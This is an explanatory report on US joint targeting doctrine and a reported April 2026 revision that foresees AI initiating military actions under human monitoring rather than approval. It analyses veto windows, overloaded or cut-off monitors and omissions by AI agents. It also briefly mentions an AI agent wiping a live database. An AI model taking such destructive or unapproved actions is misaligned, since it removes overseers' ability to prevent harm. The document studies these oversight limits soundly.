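# Human monitoring and human approval of AI-initiated actions in US military targeting

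## How does the US military choose targets, and where can a person sit in the process?

Targeting is the process by which a military decides what to attack, with which weapon and for what purpose. The US military services share written guidance for it, called joint targeting doctrine. The US military approved a revision in April 2026. The new text is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it and reported that it foresees systems in which artificial intelligence starts actions while people monitor them, whereas today people start the actions.

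How much this would change depends on the action. A strike comes at the end of a long series of decisions, and software could begin many of the earlier steps without harming anyone. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the public edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, describes that series as a six-phase cycle that covers all targeting. Within the cycle is a faster six-step sequence for targets that turn up during operations.

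One hypothetical target can illustrate both. Suppose an enemy army has a truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile. The truck hides under a highway bridge, drives out to fire at an American air base, and leaves within minutes.

### Planning against a launcher that nobody has found

The cycle starts with the joint force commander, who leads the forces of every service in an operation. In phase one the commander sets objectives and gives guidance: which targets come first, how forces must identify targets, what forces may do to them, and which decisions subordinates may make in the commander's name. If the objective is to end missile attacks on the air base, the commander would probably class mobile launchers as time-sensitive targets, which are so dangerous or so fleeting that the force will pull aircraft and sensors off other work to strike them. Nobody below the joint force commander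 can put a target in that class.

Analysts called targeteers do most of the work in phase two, target development. Doctrine defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary and that the force might act against. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Steven Aftergood, 2016) quotes a Pentagon manual that sorts targets into facilities, individuals, virtual things such as websites, equipment, and organizations. The manual gives a mobile radar as an example of equipment, and a missile launcher would also fit that category.

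Targeteers study the truck as part of the missile force, a system that also includes resupply vehicles, fuel stores, command links, weather radars and roads. They ask which parts the enemy most needs and which are open to attack. Intelligence agencies may check this work, but the check is optional, and the commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies doubt the target. Every candidate target must pass validation, in which staff confirm that it serves the commander's objectives and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validated targets go on a target list, some with restrictions. Hospitals, schools and other protected places go on a no-strike list.

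In phase three, specialists match weapons to the target and work out how many they would need. They also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a given weapon could cause to civilians and civilian property at a given place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the decision to strike must not come solely from "a mechanistic or numeric process".

In phase four, the commander approves, rejects or amends a ranked list of targets, and staff turn the result into orders for particular units. Those units plan and carry out their missions in phase five. In phase six, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again. Staff can run several phases at once, and the cycle usually runs continuously.

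The launcher doesn't fit this cycle well because nobody knows where it is. Staff can still plan against it as an "on-call" target by settling the weapon, the restrictions and the approving authority in advance and leaving the time open. A good deal of human judgment therefore goes into the strike before any sensor detects the launcher.

### When the launcher appears

Once the launcher moves, the force turns to dynamic targeting, which handles targets that come up in roughly the current 24 hours. It happens within phase five, and its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

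A drone's radar picks up a long vehicle near the bridge (find). Analysts turn more sensors on it to establish its exact position and what it is (fix). They must positively identify it, which means observing and analysing its own characteristics, such as its shape or electronic signals. They also estimate how long the launcher will stay within reach, which determines how quickly the remaining steps must happen. Sensors then keep the launcher in view (track). If they lose it, the analysts have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again too.

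The decision comes in a step that the military also calls "target". Staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They choose a weapon, estimate the civilian harm, make sure that no friendly forces are in the way, and send a recommendation to the person with authority to engage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that this can take time. If that person approves, the "engage" step begins, and a crew must receive and understand the order before firing. In the "assess" step, analysts check whether the weapon hit and whether the launcher still works. If they confirm a miss, a commander may authorize a second strike.

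The 2018 doctrine gives commanders two main ways to save time when a target, such as a truck-mounted launcher, may leave within minutes. They can rehearse the procedure and settle priorities and acceptable risks before the launcher appears. They can also delegate the authority to engage to a lower headquarters with a better view of the target. In some cases, one aircraft with its own sensors and weapons can run the whole sequence with far less outside coordination and approval. The same general intelligence standards apply, though the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know a fleeting target in less detail than a planned one.

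The more detailed procedure is not public. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual that the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force share, has restricted distribution. The Army also has its own four-step method for brigades and divisions: decide, detect, deliver and assess. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, describes it in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute.

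### Who does what

The targeteer builds the case for striking the launcher but cannot order the strike. The legal adviser, a military lawyer called the staff judge advocate, cannot order it either. The lawyer reviews the choice of targets and the forces assigned to them, and advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Under the doctrine, a lawyer must be immediately available during planning and operations.

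A commander holds the authority to engage a target. The joint force commander can delegate that authority, as in the hurried case above, but some targets require approval from someone more senior. If the launcher stood among apartment blocks and the estimated civilian harm exceeded the limit set for the region, the secretary of defense or the president would have to approve the strike.

The operator, perhaps a pilot or the crew of a rocket battery, carries out the order. The law of war requires forces, including the operator, to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. If the crew can see that the supposed launcher is a milk tanker, they must stop even though the commander approved the attack.

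### Law, rules of engagement, directives and doctrine

Everyone in this chain works under four kinds of rules, which differ in who issues them and how hard they are to set aside.

| Kind of rule | Who issues it | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States, through treaties and custom | Binds the United States and its individual citizens; a commander cannot waive it |
| Rules of engagement | The president, the secretary of defense and military commanders | Bind the forces they cover; every targeting decision must take account of them |
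| Policy directive | The leadership of the Department of Defense | Binds the whole department until its leadership changes the text |
| Doctrine | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise |

Rules of engagement state when US forces may start or continue fighting. They reflect political as well as legal choices, so they can forbid a strike that the law would permit. Doctrine is less binding. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines it as the fundamental principles by which forces guide their actions, and a commander with a good enough reason may depart from it. A new edition of the targeting doctrine can therefore change what staffs plan and train for, but it cannot make an unlawful attack lawful or, by itself, approve a weapon that Pentagon policy holds back.

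### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI usually describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop ("human approval"), an action does not happen until a person starts or approves it. With a human on the loop ("human monitoring"), the machine starts the action, which goes ahead unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine starts the action and no person can stop it.

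Writers do not use "in the loop" and "on the loop" consistently. In his Modern War Institute article, Crifasi wants commanders to remain the final arbiters of lethal force and calls this "human-on-the-loop" decision-making. By the usual definition, a commander who must approve each strike beforehand is in the loop.

The Pentagon's own policy avoids loop language. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by who selects the target:

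- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

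A supervised weapon is therefore still an autonomous weapon under the directive. The directive's categories match the "loop" terms only roughly. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, human-in-the-loop control corresponds to the semi-autonomous category, and human-on-the-loop control comes closest to the operator-supervised one. An autonomous weapon with no supervising operator leaves people out of the loop. Such weapons are older than the present debate. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack radar emitters, and it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

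If an operator picks out the launcher truck under the bridge and fires a missile that homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous, however much software steers it. If the operator instead sends a drone to search a valley and destroy any launcher of that model, the drone is autonomous, even though a person chose the valley, the model and the moment of launch. This is because the directive does not count a type of equipment as a specific target group.

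Just Security describes a harder, hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The launch looks semi-autonomous because a "particular formation" is a specific target group. But the directive's definition does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

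### One operation, several answers

The directive's categories depend on one function, the selection of a target for engagement. As long as the operator selects the targets, the U.S. Department of Defense lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it has no category for a surveillance drone that chooses where to look on its own.

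The loop terms also make sense only for one function at a time, so it isn't useful to ask whether a whole operation has a human "in the loop." Suppose software detects an unusual heat signature near the bridge and sends a surveillance drone to follow it. An analyst sees the drone change course and could call it back, but nobody had to approve the move first. The analyst is on the loop for sensing. A commander then looks at the pictures and orders a strike, and a crew fires, so people are in the loop for firing. Nobody can correct the missile's final dive after launch, so everyone is out of the loop for guidance.

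A machine's ability also does not determine whether a person monitors its actions or must approve them. The US arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and Just Security describes the drone as able to carry out an entire mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. By that account, a drone built for human monitoring was operating under human approval. A change of procedure could return it to human monitoring without any change to the aircraft.

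Automation in the earlier steps is not new. In the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged commanders to automate the steps of the cycle where possible, while insisting on careful analysis. They classed targeting automation as decision support, meaning that it gets people the information they act on faster. Crifasi's proposals for the Army mostly follow that pattern. He would use software to help forecast the enemy's courses of action, recognize targets, pair them with weapons and assess the damage afterwards, and he wants doctrine to specify the points at which a person must intervene.

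An AI-initiated action is one that software begins without a person's prior command. The term covers both a camera that turns by itself to follow a truck and a missile that launches unless somebody objects in time.

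## What does the April 2026 targeting publication say?

Outsiders know the wording of the April 2026 publication only from one news report, so it is hard to establish whether the publication covers the camera, the missile or both. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and published its account on 25 June 2026, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV carried the syndicated report. The document is unclassified, but the US military approved it without an announcement and does not appear to have released it since.

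The military has published neither the April 2026 edition nor its immediate predecessor, from September 2024, so outsiders cannot compare the two. The newest public edition dates from September 2018 and replaced one from January 2013. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the April revisions "significant" and said the main ones were a new chapter that covers AI and a stronger focus on reducing harm to civilians. Civilian harm has been under scrutiny since a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

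The spokesperson also said the revision took several years. If so, work on it probably began before the September 2024 edition came out and before Donald Trump returned to office, so the AI chapter may not be his administration's work alone. Bloomberg could not tell whether the final text reflects lessons from the war with Iran.

The Air Force's own doctrine may reflect the revision. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter, announces a new edition of the service's targeting publication, released on 1 May. The editors incorporated updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, and added requirements on civilian harm. They don't specify which joint edition they used. Their summary of the targeting changes doesn't mention AI, although the newsletter lists AI among the additions to Air Force doctrine on weapons of mass destruction.

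### The reported passages

The sentence that drew the most attention, as quoted by Bloomberg, describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions" and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

The new chapter on the future of targeting says that the speed of future warfare, together with adversaries' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This goes further than human monitoring, since a completely autonomous system might have nobody watching it. The wording is also more tentative, presenting full autonomy as something that circumstances may force on the military.

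The April 2026 publication predicts that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time between detecting a target and firing at it. It also calls for using AI to close gaps in intelligence, automate the flow of data and improve the quality of information about targets. For instance, software might check whether reports on the same target from several aircraft or satellites agree. The publication says commanders will need AI to support human analysis, decisions and risk management if US forces are to keep their advantage.

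The publication also says that algorithms can take in intelligence far faster than people can, and that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply those guidelines. Some may come from the update to the Pentagon's weapons policy that a presidential memorandum ordered in June 2026.

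The April 2026 publication states, in an appendix on the military's past difficulties in bringing automation into targeting, that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Whatever tool a staff uses, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The 2018 edition by the Joint Chiefs of Staff already had an appendix called "Targeting Automation", so some of this caution may be older than the AI chapter. The appendix is weak evidence of the publication's position on AI-initiated actions in particular.

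Bloomberg's reporters also conclude that the revision opens the way for AI to make critical wartime decisions, and they call it the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. Both statements are the reporters' interpretations, and neither appears in the passages they quote.

### Starting an action and approving it

In the quoted sentence, "human in the loop" depends on who starts an action, whereas the usual definition depends on who approves it. The Washington Times (2024) illustrated the usual meaning with Israel's Iron Dome, which starts the process by detecting a rocket and predicting its path, but launches an interceptor only if a person approves.

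The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same strike. Suppose software searching radar data finds the missile launcher under the bridge without being asked to look. It matches the launcher with a rocket battery and sends a strike request to the commander, who approves it. A human is in the loop under the usual definition, but under the drafters' wording, software initiated at least part of the action.

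Suppose an officer orders a drone to hunt for launchers in the valley, and an hour later the drone destroys the truck without anyone approving that strike. A reader who considered only who initiated the action could count this as human-in-the-loop targeting, because the officer gave the order, but most people who use the phrase would not.

So a shift from human initiation to AI initiation could be modest, with machines proposing more while commanders still decide. The word "monitoring" suggests a larger change, because a commander who had to approve each strike would be doing more than monitoring. A human on the loop can normally stop the machine, and the drafters probably assume this power, but it isn't in the sentence that Bloomberg quotes. Without the surrounding text, an outsider can't rule out a monitor who can only watch.

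The phrase "completely autonomous" is just as vague. Directive 3000.09 has no such category, and Bloomberg quotes no definition from the publication. Just Security argued in July 2026 that people cannot agree even on what "autonomous weapons" means. The publication also uses the word "systems", which covers unarmed drones and headquarters software as well as weapons.

### What counts as an action?

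The biggest uncertainty is what "actions" means. On a narrow reading, it means staff work and moving sensors, so AI might start a search, redirect a surveillance drone, update a target folder or draft a strike request. On a broad reading, it also includes engagements, so AI might start an attack while a person watches.

The narrow reading fits most of what the drafters reportedly expect from AI: better data, faster comparison and support for human analysis. It also fits what the Pentagon is buying. On the day Bloomberg's story appeared, the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information sooner. An earlier version of Bloomberg's story, which Formosa Deportiva republished in Spanish as *El Pentágono ve un papel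 más amplio para la IA*, adds that the tools would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, without selecting or striking targets on their own. A network that scans continuously starts many small actions that no person individually ordered, so it could match the drafters' phrase even if it never fired a weapon.

Software can also change targeting a great deal without taking over the decision to strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled decision-support system, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. A doctrine writer who says that AI will raise the tempo of operations could mean gains of this kind.

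The broad reading starts from the publication's subject. Joint targeting doctrine covers both deciding what to attack and attacking it, and no quoted passage exempts the attack from the actions that AI might start. The publication links AI to "long range precision engagements" as well as to analysis. The remark about completely autonomous systems is even harder to limit to staff work. If the concern is an enemy whose AI makes war too fast for people, automating a target folder would help only until a commander had to approve the strike.

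Two other arguments for the broad reading are weaker than they look. One is that nobody would warn of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" about moving a camera. But the stated concern is with "AI enhanced decisions", which include a commander's decision to approve a bad strike on a machine's recommendation.

The other argument for reading "actions" as attacks is that software already starts some lesser steps, so the contrast with current practice would otherwise be false. But the contrast isn't strictly true of attacks either. The Washington Times, citing a 2017 military journal, noted that Navy ships already carried weapons that could detect, track and fire on incoming missiles without a person's command. The contrast seems to be a generalization about ordinary targeting, and it is too loose to establish what "actions" means.

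The chapter as a whole probably covers machines that start attacks, because the phrase "completely autonomous systems" makes little sense otherwise. But the sentence about AI initiating actions under human monitoring may describe something much more limited, and anyone who cites it as a plan for AI to open fire is adding a claim that isn't in the quoted words.

### The Pentagon's reply

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in a statement that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

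At first sight this contradicts the new chapter. But the official was describing the present, and the drafters agree about the present: they too describe current systems as having a human in the loop. An official can truthfully say that people make these decisions today while a chapter on the future foresees machines starting some actions later. (The second part of the statement holds only if the department doesn't count the Navy's automatic missile defenses as AI.)

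The word "always" is harder to reconcile with the chapter. It is compatible as a description of current practice, but as a promise it conflicts with any future in which the military adopts completely autonomous systems for critical decisions. The official limited the statement to "critical" decisions but didn't define them. If striking a target is critical and moving a sensor isn't, the Pentagon could follow the narrow reading and let AI start many actions while still keeping its word.

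Other officers have spoken more plainly about the future. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, as writing on X in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, reported similar assurances from commanders the day before Bloomberg's story appeared. These statements conflict with the broad reading, but public remarks bind the Pentagon less than its written policy does, and a later commander could drop them.

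Defense officials had publicly discussed giving up human approval for some machine actions two years earlier. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times at a symposium in February 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop for each "autonomous decision". At the same event, Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a change from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions, which is close to the wording Bloomberg found in the April text.

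Martell's safeguard was instead that someone who understood the technology's limits would take responsibility for deploying it. On that view, a person exercises judgment when switching the system on and need not do so again for each action it takes. Stanley, who now holds Martell's office, promised in June 2026 to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". The two positions are consistent if judgment exercised in advance counts as judgment in every later decision, but a listener would probably take Stanley to mean something stronger. Like the drafters, Martell did not specify which decisions he meant, so an "autonomous decision" could be a shot or a piece of office work.

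### What a passage about the future can authorize

A commander could not use the reported passages as permission to let AI start attacks. They forecast that the military "may" need a kind of system, but they contain no procedure to follow. Like any doctrine, they also leave the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's weapons reviews in place.

The chapter could still have effects. In the 2018 preface, the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the joint publication normally takes precedence over the services' own manuals where they conflict, so the services have reason to revise their manuals to match. Officers who want money for a more autonomous system could cite the chapter as evidence that the joint force expects to need one. Exercise designers could start testing the arrangement it describes. None of this requires a further decision about whether machines should start attacks,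 but some of it could make such a decision easier later.

Training for targeting staffs had not visibly changed by August. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), issued that month, sets out a ten-day course based on the same six-phase cycle as the 2018 doctrine. The school reviews its lessons every quarter and whenever their reference documents change, so the April revision should have prompted a review. No lesson title or objective mentions AI or automation, though instructors may raise them in class. In the seven-hour final exercise, students prepare a briefing with recommendations for the joint force commander to approve.

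## What changes when a person monitors an action instead of approving it?

If the commander in the Joint Targeting School's exercise never answers the students' recommendations, no strike takes place. Human monitoring reverses that default. The machine displays what it is about to do and goes ahead if nobody answers.

A person who checks every proposed action and decides on it in time gets the same result whether the rule requires approval or only monitoring. The results differ when the person is busy, unsure or cut off from the machine.

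### One launcher under both rules

Suppose again that software spots what looks like the missile launcher near the highway bridge and picks a rocket battery to strike it. An officer's screen shows the radar image, a map, how closely the vehicle matches a launcher, the proposed weapon and an estimate of civilian harm. The launcher will probably stay within reach for six minutes. The rockets need two minutes to arrive, so the battery must fire within four. A careful check takes the officer three minutes. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

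Under human approval, the screen shows a request and the officer has four minutes to say yes, whereas under human monitoring it shows a notice that the battery will fire in four minutes, along with a way to stop it. Those four minutes are the veto window, which runs from when a monitor can first see the machine's intended action to the last moment anyone can stop it. Nobody can recall these rockets, so the window closes at launch.

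| The officer's situation | Human approval | Human monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Free, and decides in time | The battery fires if the officer says yes | The battery fires unless the officer says no |
| Busy with another target | The battery holds fire | The battery fires at a target that nobody has checked |
| Still unsure after four minutes | The battery holds fire | The battery fires |
| Cut off from the battery | The battery holds fire | The battery fires, unless its designers made it wait for the link to return |

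Suppose the image is blurred and the vehicle could be a milk tanker. An approver can keep asking for better pictures, and the tanker is safe in the meantime. A monitor who wants better pictures has to stop the launch first, based only on a doubt, and may let a real launcher escape.

The two deadlines also have different origins. The approver's deadline depends on when the launcher is likely to leave, and if the approver misses it, the force loses a chance to strike. Someone on the officer's own side sets the monitor's countdown and could shorten it to two minutes to be surer of hitting the launcher. The officer would then not have time to finish a three-minute check.

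If the vehicle is the launcher and the officer is too busy to respond, requiring human approval leaves the air base exposed to another missile. The choice of default therefore determines whether the people near the vehicle or the people at the base bear the risk when the officer can't respond.

Some critics think approval is also too weak. Sharkey (2018) wrote *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group that he chaired. The paper sorts human control into five levels. At the third, a program selects a target and a human must approve the attack. At the fourth, the human has only a limited time to veto it. Sharkey rejects approval because people tend to accept what a computer suggests. He rejects the veto because it leaves no room for doubt and, in his view, undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians.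 He is willing to consider two levels, one where a person deliberates about the target before any attack begins and one where a person chooses from a list of targets with enough time to think.

### Counting what the officer doesn't reach

A simple calculation shows how much the default matters. It is illustrative, and none of its numbers come from a real system.

Suppose software proposes N actions an hour and a share p of them are wrong. The officer reviews a share c in time, which means reaching a decision before the deadline. Among the wrong actions that the officer reviews, the officer catches a share d. Assume that the officer never stops a correct action, and that wrong actions are as likely as correct ones to get a review. The number of wrong actions that go ahead is then:

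- under approval, N·p·c·(1−d)
- under monitoring, N·p·[c(1−d) + (1−c)]

Both formulas include c(1−d), which covers the errors that the officer looks at but misses. The monitoring formula also adds (1−c) for the errors that the officer never looks at.

If the software now proposes 60 actions an hour and 5% of them are wrong, 57 are correct and 3 are wrong. At three minutes each, the officer can review 20 of the 60, so c is one third. On average, those 20 include 19 correct actions and 1 wrong one. If the officer catches 80% of the errors, approval yields 19 correct actions and 0.2 wrong ones. Under monitoring, the other 40 also go ahead, which adds 38 correct actions and 2 wrong ones.

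Next, let the officer rush. At one minute each, the officer gets through all 60 but catches only 40% of the errors.

| Officer's pace | Rule | Correct actions an hour | Wrong actions an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews 20 carefully | Approval | 19 | 0.2 |
| Reviews 20 carefully | Monitoring | 57 | 2.2 |
| Rushes through all 60 | Approval | 57 | 1.8 |
| Rushes through all 60 | Monitoring | 57 | 1.8 |

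The two rules differ only in what happens to actions the officer does not review in time, so they have the same result if the officer reviews everything. A promise that a human will approve every action therefore gives little assurance unless we know roughly how many actions that person has to approve. In this example, rushed approval lets through 1.8 wrong actions an hour, which is much closer to careful monitoring (2.2) than to careful approval (0.2).

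Rushing also has opposite effects under the two rules. It lets through nine times as many errors under approval, because the officer approves actions that would otherwise have lapsed. Under monitoring it lets through slightly fewer, because a rushed officer stops 40% of all errors, while a careful one reviews only a third of the actions and catches 80% of the errors in that third, or about 27% of the total. If rushing cut the catch rate below 27%, the monitor would stop more errors by slowing down.

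Monitoring lets through more errors than approval does, but also more correct actions. Among the 40 actions that the officer never reviews, there are 19 correct ones for each wrong one, a ratio that depends only on the software's error rate. That trade-off looks good for camera movements but could be terrible for rocket strikes near houses.

The Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, shows when a force might accept monitoring in place of approval. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls the gun directly, but the operator can turn on an automatic mode when more threats approach than a person can track and engage. A person could then review almost none of the shots, and a missed missile could sink the ship. Mistakes are also less likely than on a road with milk tankers, because the targets are flying at the ship.

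The calculation doesn't account for errors that come in clusters, as real ones often do. Software that mistakes one milk tanker for a launcher may make the same mistake across the region. The calculation also treats reviews as random, but an officer would choose which actions to review, and checking the strikes nearest to houses first would prevent more harm with the same number of reviews. Finally, the formulas give approvers and monitors the same catch rate, although people may be more alert in one role than the other, which experiments would need to test.

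### Which actions can someone undo?

The harm from an unreviewed error depends heavily on whether someone can reverse it. AI might initiate actions at every stage of the targeting sequence, from finding a launcher to checking its wreckage.

Moving a sensor is the easiest action to reverse. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe a design by their company, Scale AI, in which a crude sensor picks up an anomaly and instantly tasks a better sensor to investigate. An operator who disagrees can send the better sensor back, but can't recover what it would have seen in the meantime. If it had been tracking a second launcher, analysts may have to find that launcher again.

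Staff can also reverse a nomination by taking the vehicle off the target list, but the belief behind it may be harder to correct. Once a list describes a milk tanker as a missile launcher, the weapons specialists and the lawyer all start from that description, and the commander may assume that several people have confirmed it. An early error that anyone could have corrected can then lead to a strike that a human approved. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, argues that algorithms increasingly determine which information commanders see and which targets get priority before any human decides. The research organization CNA (2018) concluded from recent battlefield experience that controlling only the "trigger pull" will not adequately protect civilians.

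Staff can change the pairing of a weapon with a target until the weapon fires, but until they do, the assigned battery may be unavailable for a more urgent job. Pairing can also lead almost directly to firing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list creating and transmitting target assignment messages or execution orders among the functions of AI decision-support systems. They present this as a way of carrying out a decision, so a person has presumably already made it. If software sent the order while a commander only monitored, a crew trained to fire on receipt would fire without the commander's approval.

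A person can stop an attack only before impact, and whether they can still do so after launch depends on the weapon. An operator in contact with a circling drone may be able to call off its attack. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that finds its own target where communications don't work, and nobody could stop it after launch.

Analysts can correct a damage assessment, but perhaps not before somebody acts on it and people die. If software wrongly reports that the rockets missed, it may prompt a second strike on a road now full of rescuers. If it wrongly reports a hit, the force may stop looking for a launcher that can still fire.

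Reversibility is thus a rough guide to where monitoring is tolerable, but not every step before firing is safe. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposes giving AI more latitude in gathering intelligence and classifying sensor data, while requiring immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. Requiring approval for the choice of target as well as the shot partly addresses CNA's concern.

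Army Cyber Command runs and defends the Army's computer networks and attacks enemy ones. Its staff watch how its AI agents perform and decide, task by task, what to let them do alone. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying in October 2026 that all the agents' work still had a human in the loop. A unit that works this way could move from approval to monitoring through many small decisions, without announcing a change of policy.

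### The Pentagon's network of agents

Agent Network, a set of AI tools that the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, is an example of software starting staff work. Its agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they turn what they find in intelligence feeds into options for commanders within seconds. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The project builds on work by Palantir, whose software underlies the Maven Smart System, and by a newer company, Lumbra. Its first uses involve military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent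 Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

Suppose one of these agents finds a report of a long vehicle near the bridge. It might pull up older radar images, compare them and draft a strike option. Nobody asked for that particular search, so it is an AI-initiated action. If the commander ignores the option, no strike follows. The strike would still need human approval, provided the network stays within the limits the Department of War describes.

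The commander has less control over what never appears on the screen. If the agents mistake the real launcher for a truck, discard it, and offer a decoy instead, the commander can reject the decoy but cannot choose the launcher. A careful review of the options would not reveal the omission. Someone would have to check a sample of what the agents discarded, and the Pentagon's announcement does not mention such a check.

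The project could also expand. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, the project's scope runs from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Helping to execute the kill chain could mean passing a commander's order to a battery faster, or it could mean more than the June announcement allows for.

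People may struggle to monitor the agents even if the agents never go beyond staff work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a defense intelligence security official from outside the project, who described tracking every agent's performance as a major challenge and governing all of them as nearly impossible. One official's impression is thin evidence, but it is plausible because each new agent adds proposed actions, while the number of people who can review them may stay the same. Some actions in office work are also hard to reverse. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, told Defense One about a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

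### What a monitor needs

A military could say a person is monitoring an action even if that person has little chance of preventing a bad strike. To have a real chance, the person needs a working communications link, enough time to intervene, and a working abort function. The system also needs limits that still hold when those three fail.

Monitoring requires a link that carries information to the monitor and commands back to the weapon. Designers must also decide what the weapon does when the link breaks. By jamming the signal, an enemy could disable a weapon designed to hold fire, or leave nobody able to stop one designed to continue. In the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select and engage new targets after losing contact, only those an operator had already selected. The 2023 edition no longer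 states this rule. The effect is unclear, because a weapon that began choosing its own targets would no longer meet the definition of a semi-autonomous system anyway. Neither edition's restriction on semi-autonomous weapons would cover a supervised autonomous weapon, which is meant to select targets itself.

The veto window must be longer than the review, but even then it may be too short if proposals overlap. In the launcher example, the officer has four minutes to do a three-minute check, which is enough for one target. If a second proposal arrives a minute after the first, the officer can't start checking it for another two minutes, and its window closes before the check is finished. With a new proposal every minute, one officer will miss about two out of three. Three officers could keep up only if none of them took a break. A military that advertises a four-minute veto window should therefore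 also say how many windows each monitor has open at once.

A monitor also needs a way to stop the weapon when the weapon itself is the problem. In 2003, US Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Defense One (2015) notes that the crews had physical access to the system and could disable it to prevent further losses. Operators have no such access to a drone over enemy territory, so they must rely on radio and software to abort, and either may have failed or come under enemy control. The current edition of the Department of Defense directive requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, along with feedback on its status. If an abort command cannot reach the weapon in time, a monitor who recognizes the milk tanker cannot act on the legal duty to cancel the attack.

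Under the directive's definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon could meet that definition if the operator was able to stop it after the first missile and before the tenth. The definition doesn't guarantee a veto over the first shot or over each later one, though people may imagine such a veto when they hear that a human is "on the loop".

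A person monitoring a strike needs the authority to stop it as well as the technical means. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* argues that a human who reenters an autonomous weapon's decision process needs an established structure of authority and accountability. A junior officer who isn't sure they are allowed to stop a strike, or who expects to be blamed if a launcher escapes, may let it go ahead.

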